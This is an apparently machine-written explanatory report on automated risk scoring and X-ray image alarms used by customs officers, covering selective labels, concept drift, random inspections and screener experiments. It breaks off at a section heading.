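# Automated decision support for frontline customs officers: security and oversight risks at ports of entry

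## How a customs officer comes to inspect or release a consignment

Customs services control the goods that enter and leave a country. They collect duties and taxes on lawful trade and look for drugs, weapons, dangerous products and falsely described goods. They cannot open everything. The European Union imports about 600 million conventional items a year, and another 5.9 billion e-commerce items arrived in 2025, according to an article by the European Commission's customs director in *Protecting Society* (2026), an issue of the World Customs Organization's magazine, WCO News.

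Customs therefore has to choose which consignments, vehicles or bags to inspect. This step is called selection, or targeting at US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), and software now does part of it. Decision support is software that advises an officer to inspect or release, while the officer formally decides. Frontline officers are those who read the scans, question the drivers or open the goods.

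A container landing at Douala in Cameroon and a lorry driving into Texas from Mexico go through similar steps. Customs receives data, software or staff assess the risk, a machine X-rays the cargo, someone reads the image, and officers either open the cargo for inspection or release it. The order of these steps and the information each officer sees differ between the two places.

### From declaration to inspection channel

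Customs receives data about a consignment before any officer sees the goods. A carrier's manifest lists the cargo. The importer or an agent files a declaration that gives the goods, their value, their origin and their tariff code, a number from the international Harmonized System (HS) that helps determine the duty. The software relies entirely on these statements, which come from people with money at stake, and on the customs service's existing records about them.

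A risk profile is a rule or statistical model that marks a declaration for a check. *Inspecting less to inspect better* (Geourjon, Laporte and colleagues, 2012) describes how five West African customs services were building such profiles. The design flags any trader, product or route with no history in the database for inspection. It also applies fixed rules, such as a value above a set amount, along with officers' suspicions, and scores declarations based on past fraud. Finally, it selects some declarations at random so that neither traders nor dishonest officials can learn the criteria and work around them.

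The score starts from simple ratios. If an importer has filed 50 declarations and customs found fraud in 4 of them, that importer's fraud frequency is 0.08. The service works out the same ratio for the tariff code, the country of origin, the shipping agent and so on. Simple systems then take the average, or just the highest value. More elaborate ones estimate a weight for each ratio from past declarations:

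P(fraud) = α + β₁f₁ + β₂f₂ + … + βₙfₙ + ε

Each f is a past fraud frequency, each β is its weight, α is a constant, and ε is what the criteria leave unexplained. A threshold turns the result into a decision.

The method used to combine the ratios can change the outcome for the same container. Suppose the importer's ratio is 0.08, the product's is 0.05 and the country's is 0.02, and the service inspects anything above 0.06. If the service averages the ratios, the score is 0.05 and it releases the container, but if it takes the highest, the score is 0.08 and officers open it.

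The threshold assigns the declaration to an inspection channel: green for release, yellow for a document check, or red for a physical inspection. Colours vary between countries. In the system that the inspection company Cotecna developed for Senegal, blue meant release without inspection, green a document check, yellow an inspection at the importer's premises, orange a document check with a scan, and red a physical inspection.

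The computer makes this assignment as soon as it has the data, using criteria and thresholds that people chose earlier for all declarations. In Senegal's blue channel, the system issued the release automatically and no frontline officer looked at the case, so there is little basis for saying that an officer formally decides there.

The ratios are also limited because they count only the fraud that customs found and recorded, so an importer whose fraud went undetected scores the same as an honest one. Geourjon and colleagues named the lack of reliable records of detected fraud as the main obstacle to building such systems. They wanted a database that links each violation, item by item, to the declaration it came from.

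### A container at Douala

Douala scans practically every container, so selection comes later, when customs decides whether to unpack a container. When the port began scanning in 2005, it had one mobile scanner at the end of clearance, for containers that customs had already judged high-risk. The government decided on systematic scanning in 2016. In 2025, the port unloaded 128,358 import containers and scanned 128,066, by Cameroon Customs' own count in WCO News. Most of the rest were tanks, open-topped units and oversized loads that do not fit the machine, and officers usually inspect those by hand.

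The container goes to the scanning site straight after unloading. Software checks the scan image against the manifest and the declaration for anomalies. The inspector handling the declaration can then compare the image with the trader's account of the goods.

*The challenges of X-ray image analysis and the value of training* (Bracceschi, 2021) describes what the inspector sees, from a training provider's perspective. The machine colours materials by atomic composition, showing organic matter in orange, metal in blue, and inorganic or mixed material in green. Different materials that overlap can also appear green. Dense goods look dark, and where the beam cannot get through, the usual advice is to scan again from another angle or open the load. A uniform cargo is much easier to read than a mixed one. Objects near the X-ray source look larger and sit higher in the picture, so it takes training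 to tell a package lying on the container floor from one hidden inside the floor.

Bracceschi puts the time needed to read a vehicle image at only a few minutes. Douala averaged about 350 import containers a day in 2025. Each scanner can process up to 100 an hour, so the two import machines could in principle scan a day's containers in under two hours. At three minutes an image, one person would need more than 17 hours to read them all. The three minutes is an assumption, but the gap is wide enough that reading the images, rather than scanning the containers, is likely to be the main constraint.

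In two cases at the port, scans revealed goods that did not match the declaration. In one, the importer had declared only vehicles, but the inspector saw other goods in the image. A physical inspection then established what they were, their quantity and the duty payable. In the other, an exporter had declared sawn timber, which qualified for an exemption, but the image showed squared logs. Customs charged the additional duty and tax.

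Cameroon Customs credits scanner images with almost 90% of the declarations corrected in 2025 in its Littoral 1 sector, which covers the port. This figure deserves some caution because a port that scans nearly everything has an image in nearly every case, and a count of corrections cannot show how many false declarations both the software and the inspector missed. The customs service estimated that processing a declaration with a scanned container took about 1.2 days on average. Reading the image takes up a very small part of that time.

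### A lorry at the United States land border

*Land Port Inspections* (2025) gives the fullest account of lorry inspections. It is a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO staff watched officers at work at several crossings.

Before the lorry arrives, CBP staff use manifests, past inspections and intelligence to identify high-risk cargo for more research and possibly a full inspection. They can also place a "lookout" on a person or vehicle linked to known criminals, and the officer at the crossing sees this alert on their system.

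At crossings with the newer equipment, the lorry then drives through an X-ray portal on its way to the booth. The portal scans the cab at low energy, because the driver is still inside, and the trailer at varying energies. Drivers may decline the scan and take another lane. Many lorries reach the booth without this scan. In fiscal year 2024, CBP scanned 27% of commercial vehicles at the southwest border, counting all its large scanners.

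The image goes to a command centre, where officers look for anomalies and send their finding to the officer in the booth. The booth officer checks the documents and any lookouts, and questions the driver whether or not the scan showed an anomaly. The officer then either releases the lorry or refers it to what CBP calls secondary inspection.

In secondary inspection, officers can bring dogs, feed a small camera into a fuel tank, or run a density meter over tyres and door panels to find cavities that have been filled. If they find something, they may unload the cargo, dismantle parts of the vehicle or drill into them. A handheld analyser can indicate what an unknown powder might be.

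Knowledge is more scattered than in Douala. One officer reads the image without having met the driver, and another meets the driver and works from the first officer's finding. When GAO reported, CBP's stand-alone scanners also could not attach an officer's decision to the relevant scan. A service that cannot link the image, the decision and what officers found in the trailer will struggle to learn whether its officers read the images correctly, and will have poor material for training software to read them. CBP was seeking a common platform that would join scans to manifests and let officers review them remotely.

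### Three kinds of decision support

Risk scores on declarations are the oldest and most widespread kind of decision support. Mikuriya, then secretary general of the World Customs Organization, and Cantens noted in *If algorithms dream of Customs, do customs officials dream of algorithms?* (2020) that for more than 20 years most customs services had either built risk analysis into their computer systems or accepted that they needed to. They found machine learning much rarer in daily work. Researchers had published many fraud-detection models, but few were in operation, partly because a laboratory model is hard to fit into an ageing customs system, and partly because the revenue gain did not always justify the cost.

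WTO (2022) reported that over half of the customs administrations answering a 2021 survey already used connected sensors, AI or machine learning, but that grouping is too broad to show how many used risk scoring. According to WCO News, 26 administrations had the World Customs Organization's Cargo Targeting System, which analyses manifests and transport documents, by June 2026. Risk scoring is routine in 2026, but it is much less clear how many of the scores come from machine learning and how many from hand-written rules.

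An image alarm is a mark that software places on an X-ray image to show a suspected item. According to WCO News, Douala's scanning system already includes automated anomaly detection, which is software of this kind.

In the United States, GAO described CBP in September 2025 as having explored such algorithms, with three development contracts dating from 2023. By May 2026, a CBP official said the agency was embedding AI models in its cargo scanning to flag suspected contraband for officers to review, MeriTalk reported. That description does not show how many lanes have the models. CBP has also asked industry for information on AI image analysis, according to CDO Magazine, which suggests that the agency is still considering what to buy. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) counted 83 AI uses at CBP, but these include facial recognition and many other uses besides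 cargo, so the total does not show how widely CBP uses AI in cargo scanning.

Text assistants are the newest kind. They use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to summarise documents or suggest a tariff code from a description of the goods. WCO's *The Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Customs* (2025), a guide for customs services that does not represent the organization's official position, includes generative AI among the trends in the field and hallucinations, or confident false output, among its problems. It is hard to find evidence that frontline officers rely on such assistants. Mikuriya and Cantens mentioned customs chatbots in Australia and the United Kingdom, but these answered questions from the public. It is safest to regard text assistants for officers as experimental in 2026.

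These tools fail in different ways because they use different information. A risk score would have flagged the squared logs at Douala only if the exporter, the product or the route had a bad record. The export papers described the logs as sawn timber, so a text assistant could easily have confirmed the code. Only the image showed the logs. For a bag of cocaine inside a dense load of machine parts, the image might be the least useful source and the importer's record the most useful.

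### Measuring the errors

Hit rate is the share of cases with contraband or fraud that the software flags. If 20 lorries carry drugs and the software flags 16 of them, the hit rate is 80%. Customs services also use the phrase for a different quantity, the share of inspections that find something, and the two are often confused.

The false-alarm rate is the share of lawful cases that the software flags. If 500 lorries carry only what their papers list and the software flags 25 of them, the false-alarm rate is 5%.

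Prevalence is the share of all cases that contain contraband or fraud. If 20 lorries in 10,000 carry drugs, prevalence is 0.2%, and at that level even a good system can flag more lawful lorries than ones carrying drugs. Prevalence is also the measure that customs services know least about. Geourjon and colleagues reported that services in Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Mali and Senegal generally detected fraud in less than 3% of cases while intrusively inspecting large numbers of containers. The true rate could be higher, because inspectors miss some fraud and some take bribes to ignore it.

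Over-reliance, which psychologists also call automation bias, means following the software when the officer's other information should have led to a different decision. For example, an inspector might notice a dark block in an image of a load of clothing but release the container because the software raised no alarm. Under-use means ignoring sound advice because of distrust, workload or self-interest. For example, when the yard is full, an officer might receive a red-channel declaration with a high risk score and release the goods after only a glance at the invoice.

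A bad outcome alone does not show that an officer relied too much or too little on the system. An officer who follows a wrong alarm may have had no reason to doubt it, and one who overrides a correct alarm may have had a decent reason at the time.

### Wrongful release and needless inspection

A customs decision can go wrong in two ways, and different people pay.

A wrongful release lets contraband or fraud through. The treasury loses the duty, honest competitors face a rival who has not paid it, and drugs, weapons or unsafe toys reach the public. Most of those harmed never learn that a particular container was the cause, and the officer usually doesn't either, unless police or auditors later trace the goods back to it.

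A needless inspection delays lawful goods. It affects the importer and the carrier most, since they lose time and the load is sometimes damaged, but it also delays everyone behind them in the queue. GAO describes manual inspection as costly and time-consuming. Customs also loses officer hours that it could have spent on another lorry. The error is visible at once because the driver complains, the broker telephones, and the record shows an inspection that found nothing.

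That difference in visibility affects officers' incentives. An office that judges its staff by complaints and waiting times will push them towards release, while one that has just had a scandal over a missed shipment will push them towards inspection. Software that flags declarations above a certain score involves the same trade-off, because lowering the threshold catches more fraud but also stops more honest traders. Choosing a threshold therefore means deciding how many delayed importers one intercepted shipment is worth, even if nobody states the figure.

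### The officer as a check on the software

Customs services present the officer as the safeguard because he or she makes the final decision, using the software's advice. To catch the software's mistakes, the officer needs time to look and information the software did not have, but officers at the border are often short of both.

A risk score can draw on every declaration an importer has filed. An officer who receives only a channel colour, or a score without the reasons for it, cannot practically redo that analysis in the minutes available. The officer can disagree with the result but cannot easily say where it went wrong. Image alarms are easier to check because the officer can see the same image and the place the software marked. Even so, the officer has only a few minutes to check the whole load, and nothing prompts a closer look at the areas the software left unmarked.

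Officers can question the driver and send for a dog, but they learn most by opening the goods, and they mostly open goods that a person or a system has already selected. Inspection therefore exposes the mistake when the software wrongly flags a lorry, but a lorry that it wrongly clears often leaves without anyone having had a reason to look inside.

Geourjon and colleagues counted dependence on human judgment as a major shortcoming of the older selection methods, because officials may have interests of their own. Customs services therefore introduced scores partly to limit the discretion of the same officers who now serve as the safeguard against faulty scores. A service can want both the limit and the safeguard, but every restriction it puts on overriding the software to prevent corruption also restricts officers' power to correct the software's mistakes.

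More staff would ease the shortage of time, but they are not arriving as fast as the scanners. Benedict (2026), in *Border Security*, told a congressional subcommittee that officials at all four US field offices with portals ahead of the booth said they did not always have enough people to use them fully. In its request to industry, CBP said it wanted AI partly because there are more scans than its staff can analyse. If CBP buys image alarms for this reason, its officers will not have much time to check the alarms.

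## What calculations and tests on past customs data show

### Ten thousand vehicles, twenty with contraband

Suppose 10,000 vehicles reach a crossing and 20 of them carry contraband, a prevalence of 0.2%. The software has a hit rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 25%. These numbers are illustrative, although an experiment in the next section used software with the same hit and false-alarm rates.

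| | Contraband | Lawful load | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 15 | 2,495 | 2,510 |
| No alarm | 5 | 7,485 | 7,490 |
| Total | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

Only 15 of the software's 2,510 alarms are right, or 0.6%.

Officers cannot open all 2,510 vehicles that set off alarms. If they open 250 of these at random, they can expect to find 250 × 15/2,510, or about 1.5, of the 20 loads. Without the software, 250 random openings would find an average of 0.5. The software therefore triples the expected number of loads found, but on average more than 18 still get through. Even with the software, there is about a one in five chance that officers open 250 vehicles and find nothing.

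Officers in this position have good reason to stop taking alarms seriously, because they open an average of 167 flagged vehicles for each find. An officer who waves every flagged vehicle through is right 99.4% of the time and seldom hears about the exceptions. Trusting the system blindly when it raises no alarm seems just as sensible to the officer. Of the 7,490 vehicles without an alarm, 7,485 are clean, so an officer who releases them all without looking is right 99.9% of the time. Daily experience corrects neither habit, though the first lets 15 loads through and the second lets 5 through.

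A second look by an officer helps only if the officer and the software make different mistakes. Suppose an officer reads the image of every flagged vehicle and has the same error rates as the software. If their errors are independent, the officer keeps the flag on about 11 of the 15 loads and 624 of the lawful vehicles. Opening 250 of the vehicles still flagged then finds about 4.4 loads instead of 1.5. If the dense cargo that caused the software's errors leads the officer to make the same ones, all 2,510 vehicles stay flagged and the 250 openings still find 1.5 loads.

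Of the five loads that the software did not flag, an independent reader would spot three or four, and a reader who fails on the same images would spot none. The share of contraband that gets past both checks equals the product of the two miss rates (0.25 × 0.25, or about 6%) only if officers' misses are independent of the software's. That is unlikely if officers look mainly at the places the software has marked.

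Low prevalence also makes accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, a poor measure. The software in the example is 75% accurate, while software that never raised an alarm would be 99.8% accurate. Kuo and Chou, in *Manifest Monitoring Model as Support for Customs Risk Management*, used 176,869 Taiwanese import manifests to build a neural network that predicted smuggling in 2019 with an average accuracy of nearly 83%. A customs service would also need the false-alarm rate and the prevalence to work out how many containers it would have to open for each find.

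### How a wrong profile trains the next one

The calculation above takes the hit rate as known. In practice, only inspected goods reveal whether a prediction was right. Selective labels is the term for this condition, a label being the recorded outcome from which a model learns. An error can then pass from one model to the next:

1. A profile gives a route a low score, perhaps because smugglers did not use it in the past.
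2. Officers spend their inspections on other routes.
3. The inspection records, which are the only labels, contain nothing about the low-scored route.
4. The next model trains on those records, and the lack of finds on that route counts as evidence of safety.
5. The score stays low, and officers collect still more data about the routes they were already inspecting.

In another example with invented numbers, two routes each carry 1,000 lorries a month. At first, 30 lorries on the northern route and 10 on the southern route carry contraband. Officers can open 100 lorries a month. Following the profile, they open all 100 on the northern route and find 3 loads. Then 20 of the smugglers switch to the southern route. The officers keep searching only the northern route and now find 1 load a month. The southern route still has no recorded contraband because nobody has opened a lorry there. Managers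 see finds fall by two-thirds and may conclude that enforcement is deterring smugglers, although 40 loads a month still arrive.

If officers had made 10 of their 100 monthly openings in the south, they would have found slightly fewer loads at the start, 2.8 a month instead of 3. After the switch, ten southern openings at a 3% rate would yield a load about once every three months. Officers would find nothing there in about three months out of four, so they would need to collect records for longer to detect the change. A year's records would probably show a higher rate in the south than in the north. If officers then moved 90 of the 100 openings south, they would find 2.8 loads a month, against 1 for officers who never looked there.

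Spanish data show how many kinds of goods a customs service can leave uninspected. *A Multi-Objective Bayesian Approach with Dynamic Optimization (MOBADO)* (2021) counted 131,854 combinations of product code and country of origin in Spain's 2019 declarations. Customs had no inspection results for two-thirds of them. It had inspected goods in the other 44,111 and found violations in 5,320. Yet officers had inspected laboratory reagents from the United States 8,256 times and found a violation in only 0.37% of cases.

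Spanish inspectors can open goods that the system placed in a lower channel. These inspections produce labels for goods the profile would not have selected, so an officer's override can help train the next model even when the goods turn out to be lawful. The random checks in the West African designs also prevent a model from being trained only on the results of inspections that earlier profiles selected.

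Credit-card fraud investigators face the same problem. They can telephone only a few cardholders a day about the riskiest transactions. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) points out that the same calls both check the model's predictions and supply its new labels. In customs, results also do not always reach the people who write the profiles, and officers' accounts in a later section suggest that this feedback is sparse.

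### Statistical selection compared with current practice

Selective labels also make it hard to test a model, because nobody knows what was inside the goods that customs released without inspection. One solution is to inspect everything for a while. In 2015, Australian biosecurity staff did this for one regular flight into Sydney, screening the luggage of all 3,361 passengers over about two months. They found that 6.5% of the passengers had undeclared risk material, which includes fruit and uncooked meat.

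Lane, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical profiling to predict the biosecurity risk presented by non-compliant international passengers*, used these records to compare random selection, officers' judgment and statistical models as ways of choosing whom to screen. They trained seven kinds of model on part of the data, using details such as age, occupation and reason for travel, and tested them on the rest. Officers' judgment was 1.3 times as efficient as random selection, and the models were up to 50% more efficient than the officers. If staff screened a fifth of passengers, random selection would catch 20% of the offenders, officers' judgment 26%, and the most efficient model about 39%.

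The comparison between the models and random selection is sound for that flight because the labels cover every passenger. The comparison with officers is weaker because the officers' score came from a separate survey in which more passengers broke the rules, and Lane and colleagues had to assume that the score also applied to this flight. Their data covered only one flight number and one season, and they called for larger datasets before any operational use.

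MOBADO combines past fraud rates for types of goods with limits on how many items officers can inspect. It is designed to improve on the previous year's results for several aims at once, including tax and drugs. The Spanish researchers had no data from a complete inspection. They set the system up using earlier data and tested it on 12 days of 2020 at Madrid airport. By their count, 8.37% of the inspections it recommended, together with the mandatory ones, would have found a violation. This share, which researchers call precision, was 3.52% for the existing system.

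The study reports this as a 237% increase, but 8.37 is about 2.4 times 3.52, an increase of 138%. The lower figure also seems to cover all of Spain, so part of the gap may be due to the airport's traffic. As the study states, the training data contain only what customs had previously selected.

In the same study, researchers trained a standard machine-learning model on the airport's 2020 data solely to detect violations, and its precision reached 56%. They rejected it because such a model neglects searches for drugs and weapons, which rarely find anything. A customs service that judges its software by finds per inspection will tend to get software that prioritizes violations such as undervalued telephones over drugs and weapons.

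Scarce labels are a separate problem from selective ones. In *GraphFC*, Singh, Tsai and colleagues (2023) hid 95% of the outcomes in training data from three countries' import records, to imitate a customs service that inspects 5% of imports. Their model links declarations that share an importer or a tariff code, so a declaration without a known outcome can still add information about the declarations linked to it.

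In one country, 40% of the 1% of declarations that GraphFC ranked as most suspicious were fraudulent, compared with 15% for DATE, an earlier customs model. In another the figures were 87% and 80%, and in the third there was no gain. The method does seem to help when customs has few outcomes to learn from. But Singh and colleagues chose at random which 5% of outcomes to keep, so they had a fair sample of all trade. A real service would have outcomes only for goods it already suspected, and GraphFC's results cannot show how well the model would work when trained on those.

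### Concept drift in four countries

Concept drift is a change in smuggling or fraud that makes a model trained on past cases less accurate. The smugglers who moved to the southern route caused it deliberately, but it also happens in ordinary trade as new importers appear and production moves between countries.

Kim, Mai and colleagues (2020), in *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection*, tested active learning on several years of customs records from three African countries, which they call M, N and T. Customs there had inspected nearly all imports, so the researchers had an outcome for almost every declaration and could hide these outcomes to simulate selective inspection. Each week, a model chose which goods to inspect, the researchers revealed the outcomes for those goods only, and the model trained on them before the next week. The simulation began with one month of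 data and an inspection rate of 100%, which then fell by ten percentage points a week until it reached 10%.

This design deliberately recreates selective labels, but the researchers could still see what the model missed. They scored each strategy by dividing the extra duty it recovered by the most that the same number of inspections could have recovered. One strategy inspected only the goods that DATE ranked highest. Another chose 90% of its inspections this way and the other 10% at random.

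In country T, the score was 0.156 without random inspections and 0.567 with them. The researchers estimate that the random inspections recovered only about 1% of the total duty, and most of the gain came from what the model learned. Over the same years, the main source country for one group of products in T had changed completely, a kind of shift that a model trained only on its own selections can miss. In M and N, random inspections made almost no difference.

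*Customs Fraud Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (Mai, Hoang and colleagues, 2021) added a fourth country, C, and varied the random share from zero to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. It used a different model, based on decision trees. In the table, the duty scores come from the 2020 replay, which did not include C, and the last column comes from the 2021 replay.

| Country | Import records | Fraud rate | Duty score, no random inspections | Duty score, 10% random | Best random share |
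|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0.42 million | 1.6% | 0.596 | 0.615 | 0% |
| N | 1.93 million | 4.1% | 0.832 | 0.840 | 0% |
| T | 4.17 million | 8.2% | 0.156 | 0.567 | 10% |
| C | 1.90 million | 1.7% | – | – | 20% |

The failure in T looks even worse in the later study. In the last six months of the replay, after years of training on its own selections, the model without random inspections had a precision score of 0.096, no better than the 0.100 from choosing every inspection at random. With a 10% random share, the model scored 0.447.

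In Country C, the strategy without random inspections had the best precision until 2018, so a manager comparing results in 2017 would have had good reason to drop the random checks. From 2018, choosing 20% of inspections at random did best. Over the whole period, this strategy had slightly lower precision than the one without random inspections (0.266 against 0.278), but in the final six months its precision was higher (0.299 against 0.264).

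These studies share researchers and data, so they do not count as separate confirmations. The numbers of importers and tariff codes in GraphFC's three datasets match those for C, N and T so closely that the datasets probably come from the same countries. The evidence for random inspections in customs therefore comes largely from one group's work with four countries, and the large benefit appears in one of them.

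### Detecting drift

If only some countries need random inspections, a customs service would want to know whether its own does. Mai and colleagues built a method called ADAPT that adjusts the share of inspections chosen at random each week. It measures how much the new declarations differ from those of the previous four weeks, on a scale from 0 to 1, and limits the options to shares within 0.25 of that value. It then picks one at random, favouring shares that have given better precision so far.

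In all four countries, ADAPT performed nearly as well as the best fixed share of random inspections, which the researchers could identify only with hindsight. It did particularly well on importers new to the system. In country T, it recovered 13.2% of the duty available from them, compared with 1.1% without random inspections. However, ADAPT was less precise where there was little drift. In country M, its precision averaged 0.587 over the whole period, compared with 0.655 for the strategy without random inspections.

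The drift measure alone is not a reliable guide. It settled at around 0.2 in both N and C, even though the best random share was zero in N and 20% in C. It also depends on what traders declare, and declarations may hardly change if smugglers move to a new route and copy the paperwork of the honest traders already there.

Many other detectors monitor the model's own performance, looking for a significant change in its behaviour or error rate over time. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), a survey of such methods, describes them as the most widely studied and applied. In customs, however, the error rate is known only for inspected goods. Such a detector could detect a fall in finds on the northern route, but it would have no errors to count on the southern one. Some services lack even basic performance figures, as the section on audits explains.

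### How many inspections to set aside

The customs replays support making about 10% to 20% of inspections random where trade or fraud is changing, and few or none where it is stable. In T, random shares of 10% to 30% worked well. In C, shares of 60% or more did far worse than smaller ones. A service that inspects selectively cannot easily tell whether its fraud patterns are stable, so about 10% looks like a sensible starting point. In the first study, that share barely reduced performance in M and N, while in T, selection without it performed very badly.

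Random checks that make up 10% of inspections cover only a small part of all traffic. If a customs service opens 10% of imports and a tenth of those are selected at random, random checks cover 1% of all imports.

The set-aside inspections need not be purely random. Kim and colleagues also tried choosing the cases about which the model was least certain. If s is the fraud score, from 0 to 1, they set

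uncertainty = 1 − 1.8 × |s − 0.5|

A score of 0.5 gives the maximum of 1, a score of 0.9 gives 0.28, and a score of 0 or 1 still gives 0.1, so any declaration could be inspected. The method then gives more weight to goods with more duty at stake and avoids picking many similar items.

When the researchers used only this method to choose inspections in T, it scored 0.495, against 0.111 for random choice. That advantage could matter to a service building a system from scratch. But when the method chose 10% of inspections alongside DATE, it scored 0.576, against 0.567 for random choice. The gain is so small that many services would do better with random selection, which is easier to run and harder for traders to predict. Random selection also gives an unbiased estimate of how common fraud is and can reach goods that the model wrongly classifies as safe.

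Some evidence from neighbouring fields favours little or no exploration. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) cites an experiment on credit-card data in which checking only the highest-scored transactions gave the best learning as well as high precision. *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (2025) simulated sudden changes that affected only 1% of the possible cases, and compared exploration shares of 20%, 50% and 80%. On two of the test problems, the 20% share usually detected the change soonest. With a large change in one of them, detection took about 18 time steps at 20% and 25 at 80%. These were mathematical test problems that did not model smuggling, but the results agree with the customs replays that a modest share can be enough.

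There is another argument for checking low-risk goods, which has nothing to do with training a model. Hoogstrate and Klaassen (2013), in *Information Weighted Sampling for Detecting Rare Items in Finite Populations*, considered a search for a single illicit item among N, where pᵢ is the known probability that item i is the one. If inspectors can put the items in order and keep track of what they have checked, they should simply start with the riskiest and work down. If they cannot do either, and each inspection falls on item i with probability qᵢ, the average number of inspections needed is

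μ = p₁/q₁ + p₂/q₂ + … + pₙ/qₙ

Choosing purely at random makes every qᵢ equal to 1/N, and the average is N. Inspecting in proportion to risk makes every qᵢ equal to pᵢ, so each term is 1 and the average is again N. This profiling does no better than random choice because inspectors keep rechecking the same high-risk items. The best choice is to make qᵢ proportional to the square root of pᵢ.

For example, suppose one of 100 containers holds a weapon, and ten suspicious containers share half the probability, making each nine times as risky as any of the others. Random choice and strict proportion both need 100 inspections on average. The square-root rule, which makes a suspicious container three times as likely to be inspected, needs 80. Working down an ordered list needs about 30. Good records evidently help more than a clever formula. The result also assumes that the risks are known and stay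 fixed, but smugglers have a strong incentive to hide or change them.

The replays are of little use for rare contraband such as drugs or weapons. In country T, where about 16,000 declarations arrived each week, opening 1% at random meant about 160 inspections and, at a fraud rate of 8.2%, roughly 13 examples of fraud for the model to learn from. At the crossing with 20 loads among 10,000 vehicles, officers who chose 25 of their 250 openings at random would find, on average, 0.05 loads among those 25. They would have to process about 200,000 vehicles to find one load this way. Random inspection is still useful there as a deterrent and a check on the profile, but it could take years to teach a model anything about a new method of hiding drugs.

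### Officers and smugglers in a replay

A replay of past data changes only which goods the model selects. It assumes that officers inspect whatever the model recommends and always find what the records show, but real officers may put off an inspection, do it badly or take a bribe. Random inspections seem especially vulnerable, because the officer knows that nothing in particular made the goods suspicious. If officers only glance at the goods and record them as lawful, the model receives false labels from the sample meant to correct it.

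A replay of past data also cannot show how smugglers would react. Kim and colleagues recognised that importers might work out how the model selects goods, and they designed one version to switch to random inspections whenever its recent performance became poor. But the declarations in their test came from traders who faced nearly full inspection. If customs had opened only 10% of the goods, some of those traders would probably have cheated more, or differently. The replay may therefore understate both the fraud that a lower inspection rate would encourage and the deterrent value of random checks.

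Results from live use are mixed. In 2020, asiae's *AI to Detect Customs Deception Introduced* reported that a pilot of DATE at two Nigerian ports had detected fraud about 40 times more efficiently than full inspection. This measure of efficiency counts saved effort, so a customs service could improve the figure by inspecting only a few very obvious cases and letting the rest go. Kim and colleagues, who include developers of DATE, wrote that a live pilot had shown them that concept drift could be fatal to its performance.

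Customs services are nevertheless moving towards models that update themselves. The journalist Kim (2025) reported that the Korea Customs Service planned to use such a system for express cargo and international mail from January 2026. The system would learn new risks automatically and keep revising the risk level of goods. The items officers open without its recommendation will strongly affect whether it learns to detect new kinds of smuggling or only reinforces its predictions about known kinds.

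## Experiments with officers reading X-ray images

Laboratory experiments can test how officers respond to the software's advice, whereas replays of past data rely on assumptions about it. The researchers know what every image contains, so they can count the items that people miss, which a customs service can rarely do. However, most participants have been airport security screeners or students, and very few have been customs officers.

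### Dutch and Swiss customs staff

The closest test of customs staff comes from ACXIS, an EU-funded project that developed image alarms for cargo scanners. *Validation of improved customs detection procedures*, a 2017 project report by Sterchi and Visser, describes an experiment that 46 Dutch and 21 Swiss customs employees completed. One group had neither training nor alarms, a second trained on cargo images but had no alarms, and a third had both. All participants took a test at the start and end of the study. Training consisted of two 15-minute sessions a week for four months, or eight to nine hours in all.

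Each test had two parts with 96 images each, and a quarter of the images contained illicit goods. In the first part, the goods were cigarettes, weapons or mock narcotics in the freight, and each type had its own alarm. In the second part, half of the goods were in the container's structure, and the only alarm was for anomalies in that structure.

The algorithms were still under development, so screening experts placed the alarms by hand to imitate software with a hit rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 25%. The 96 images had 18 correct alarms and 18 false ones, so half of the alarms were correct. At the crossing in the previous section, where contraband was much rarer, only 0.6% of the alarms from software with the same error rates were correct.

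Officers with alarms for cigarettes, weapons and narcotics found more of these goods than officers who trained without alarms, and they did not flag more lawful loads. The alarms helped most with guns, possibly because guns looked small in the image and were easy to overlook. The overall benefit of the alarms was about the same before and after training.

Officers who used the structure alarm found more of the goods in the container structure but missed more of those in the freight. Sterchi and Visser suggest that the alarm drew officers' attention from the freight to the structure. If most real contraband is in the freight, such an alarm could therefore reduce the total number of finds.

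The size of these effects is uncertain because the project report shows hit rates only in a bar chart, without exact numbers. Each group was also small, with roughly 15 Dutch and 7 Swiss members, and the Swiss staff had to read Dutch images that looked unfamiliar to them. Detection software has improved since 2017, and real algorithms may make different mistakes from the simulated ones. Even so, an alarm that covers only some hiding places could draw attention away from the others.

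### Alarms in the wrong place

A miscue is an alarm that marks the wrong place in an image when the real item is elsewhere in the image. For *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (2025), Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues tested 112 screeners from an international airport and analysed the results of 99.

The screeners looked at 534 colour images of cabin bags and had up to 15 seconds for each. Of these, 64 contained a bomb, 32 a gun and 32 a knife. The simulated software was meant to detect only explosives. It marked 48 of the 64 bombs, a hit rate of 75%, and gave false alarms on 32 images, about 7% of those without a bomb. The researchers told the screeners these rates and warned them that a false alarm might appear in a bag that had a gun or knife elsewhere in it. The three groups differed only in where the false alarms appeared.

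| Group | Wrong alarms on harmless bags | Miscues on bags with guns | Miscues on bags with knives | Bombs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms only | 32 | 0 | 0 | 93% |
| Miscues only | 0 | 16 | 16 | 92% |
| Both | 16 | 8 | 8 | 90% |

The groups detected bombs about equally well, but the two groups with miscues missed more knives than the group without them, a difference of about eight percentage points. The type of error had a small effect on the detection of guns and knives (partial η² = 0.05, where 0.01 counts as small and 0.06 as medium), and the effect differed between the two weapons (partial η² = 0.04). Guns are easier to recognise than knives. The group with only miscues found about as many guns as the group with only false alarms, but the group with both kinds of error found fewer.

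The average may understate how much a miscue reduces detection on a single image, because it covers all 32 images with knives, and only 16 of those had a miscue in the group whose only cues were miscues. If the whole loss came from those 16, screeners were about 16 percentage points less likely to find a knife when the alarm pointed elsewhere.

The screeners correctly dismissed most of the wrong alarms but still missed more knives, so recognising a wrong alarm is not enough to prevent misses. Because every group had alarms, the experiment cannot show whether the screeners would have done better without the software.

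### Attention drawn to the marked area

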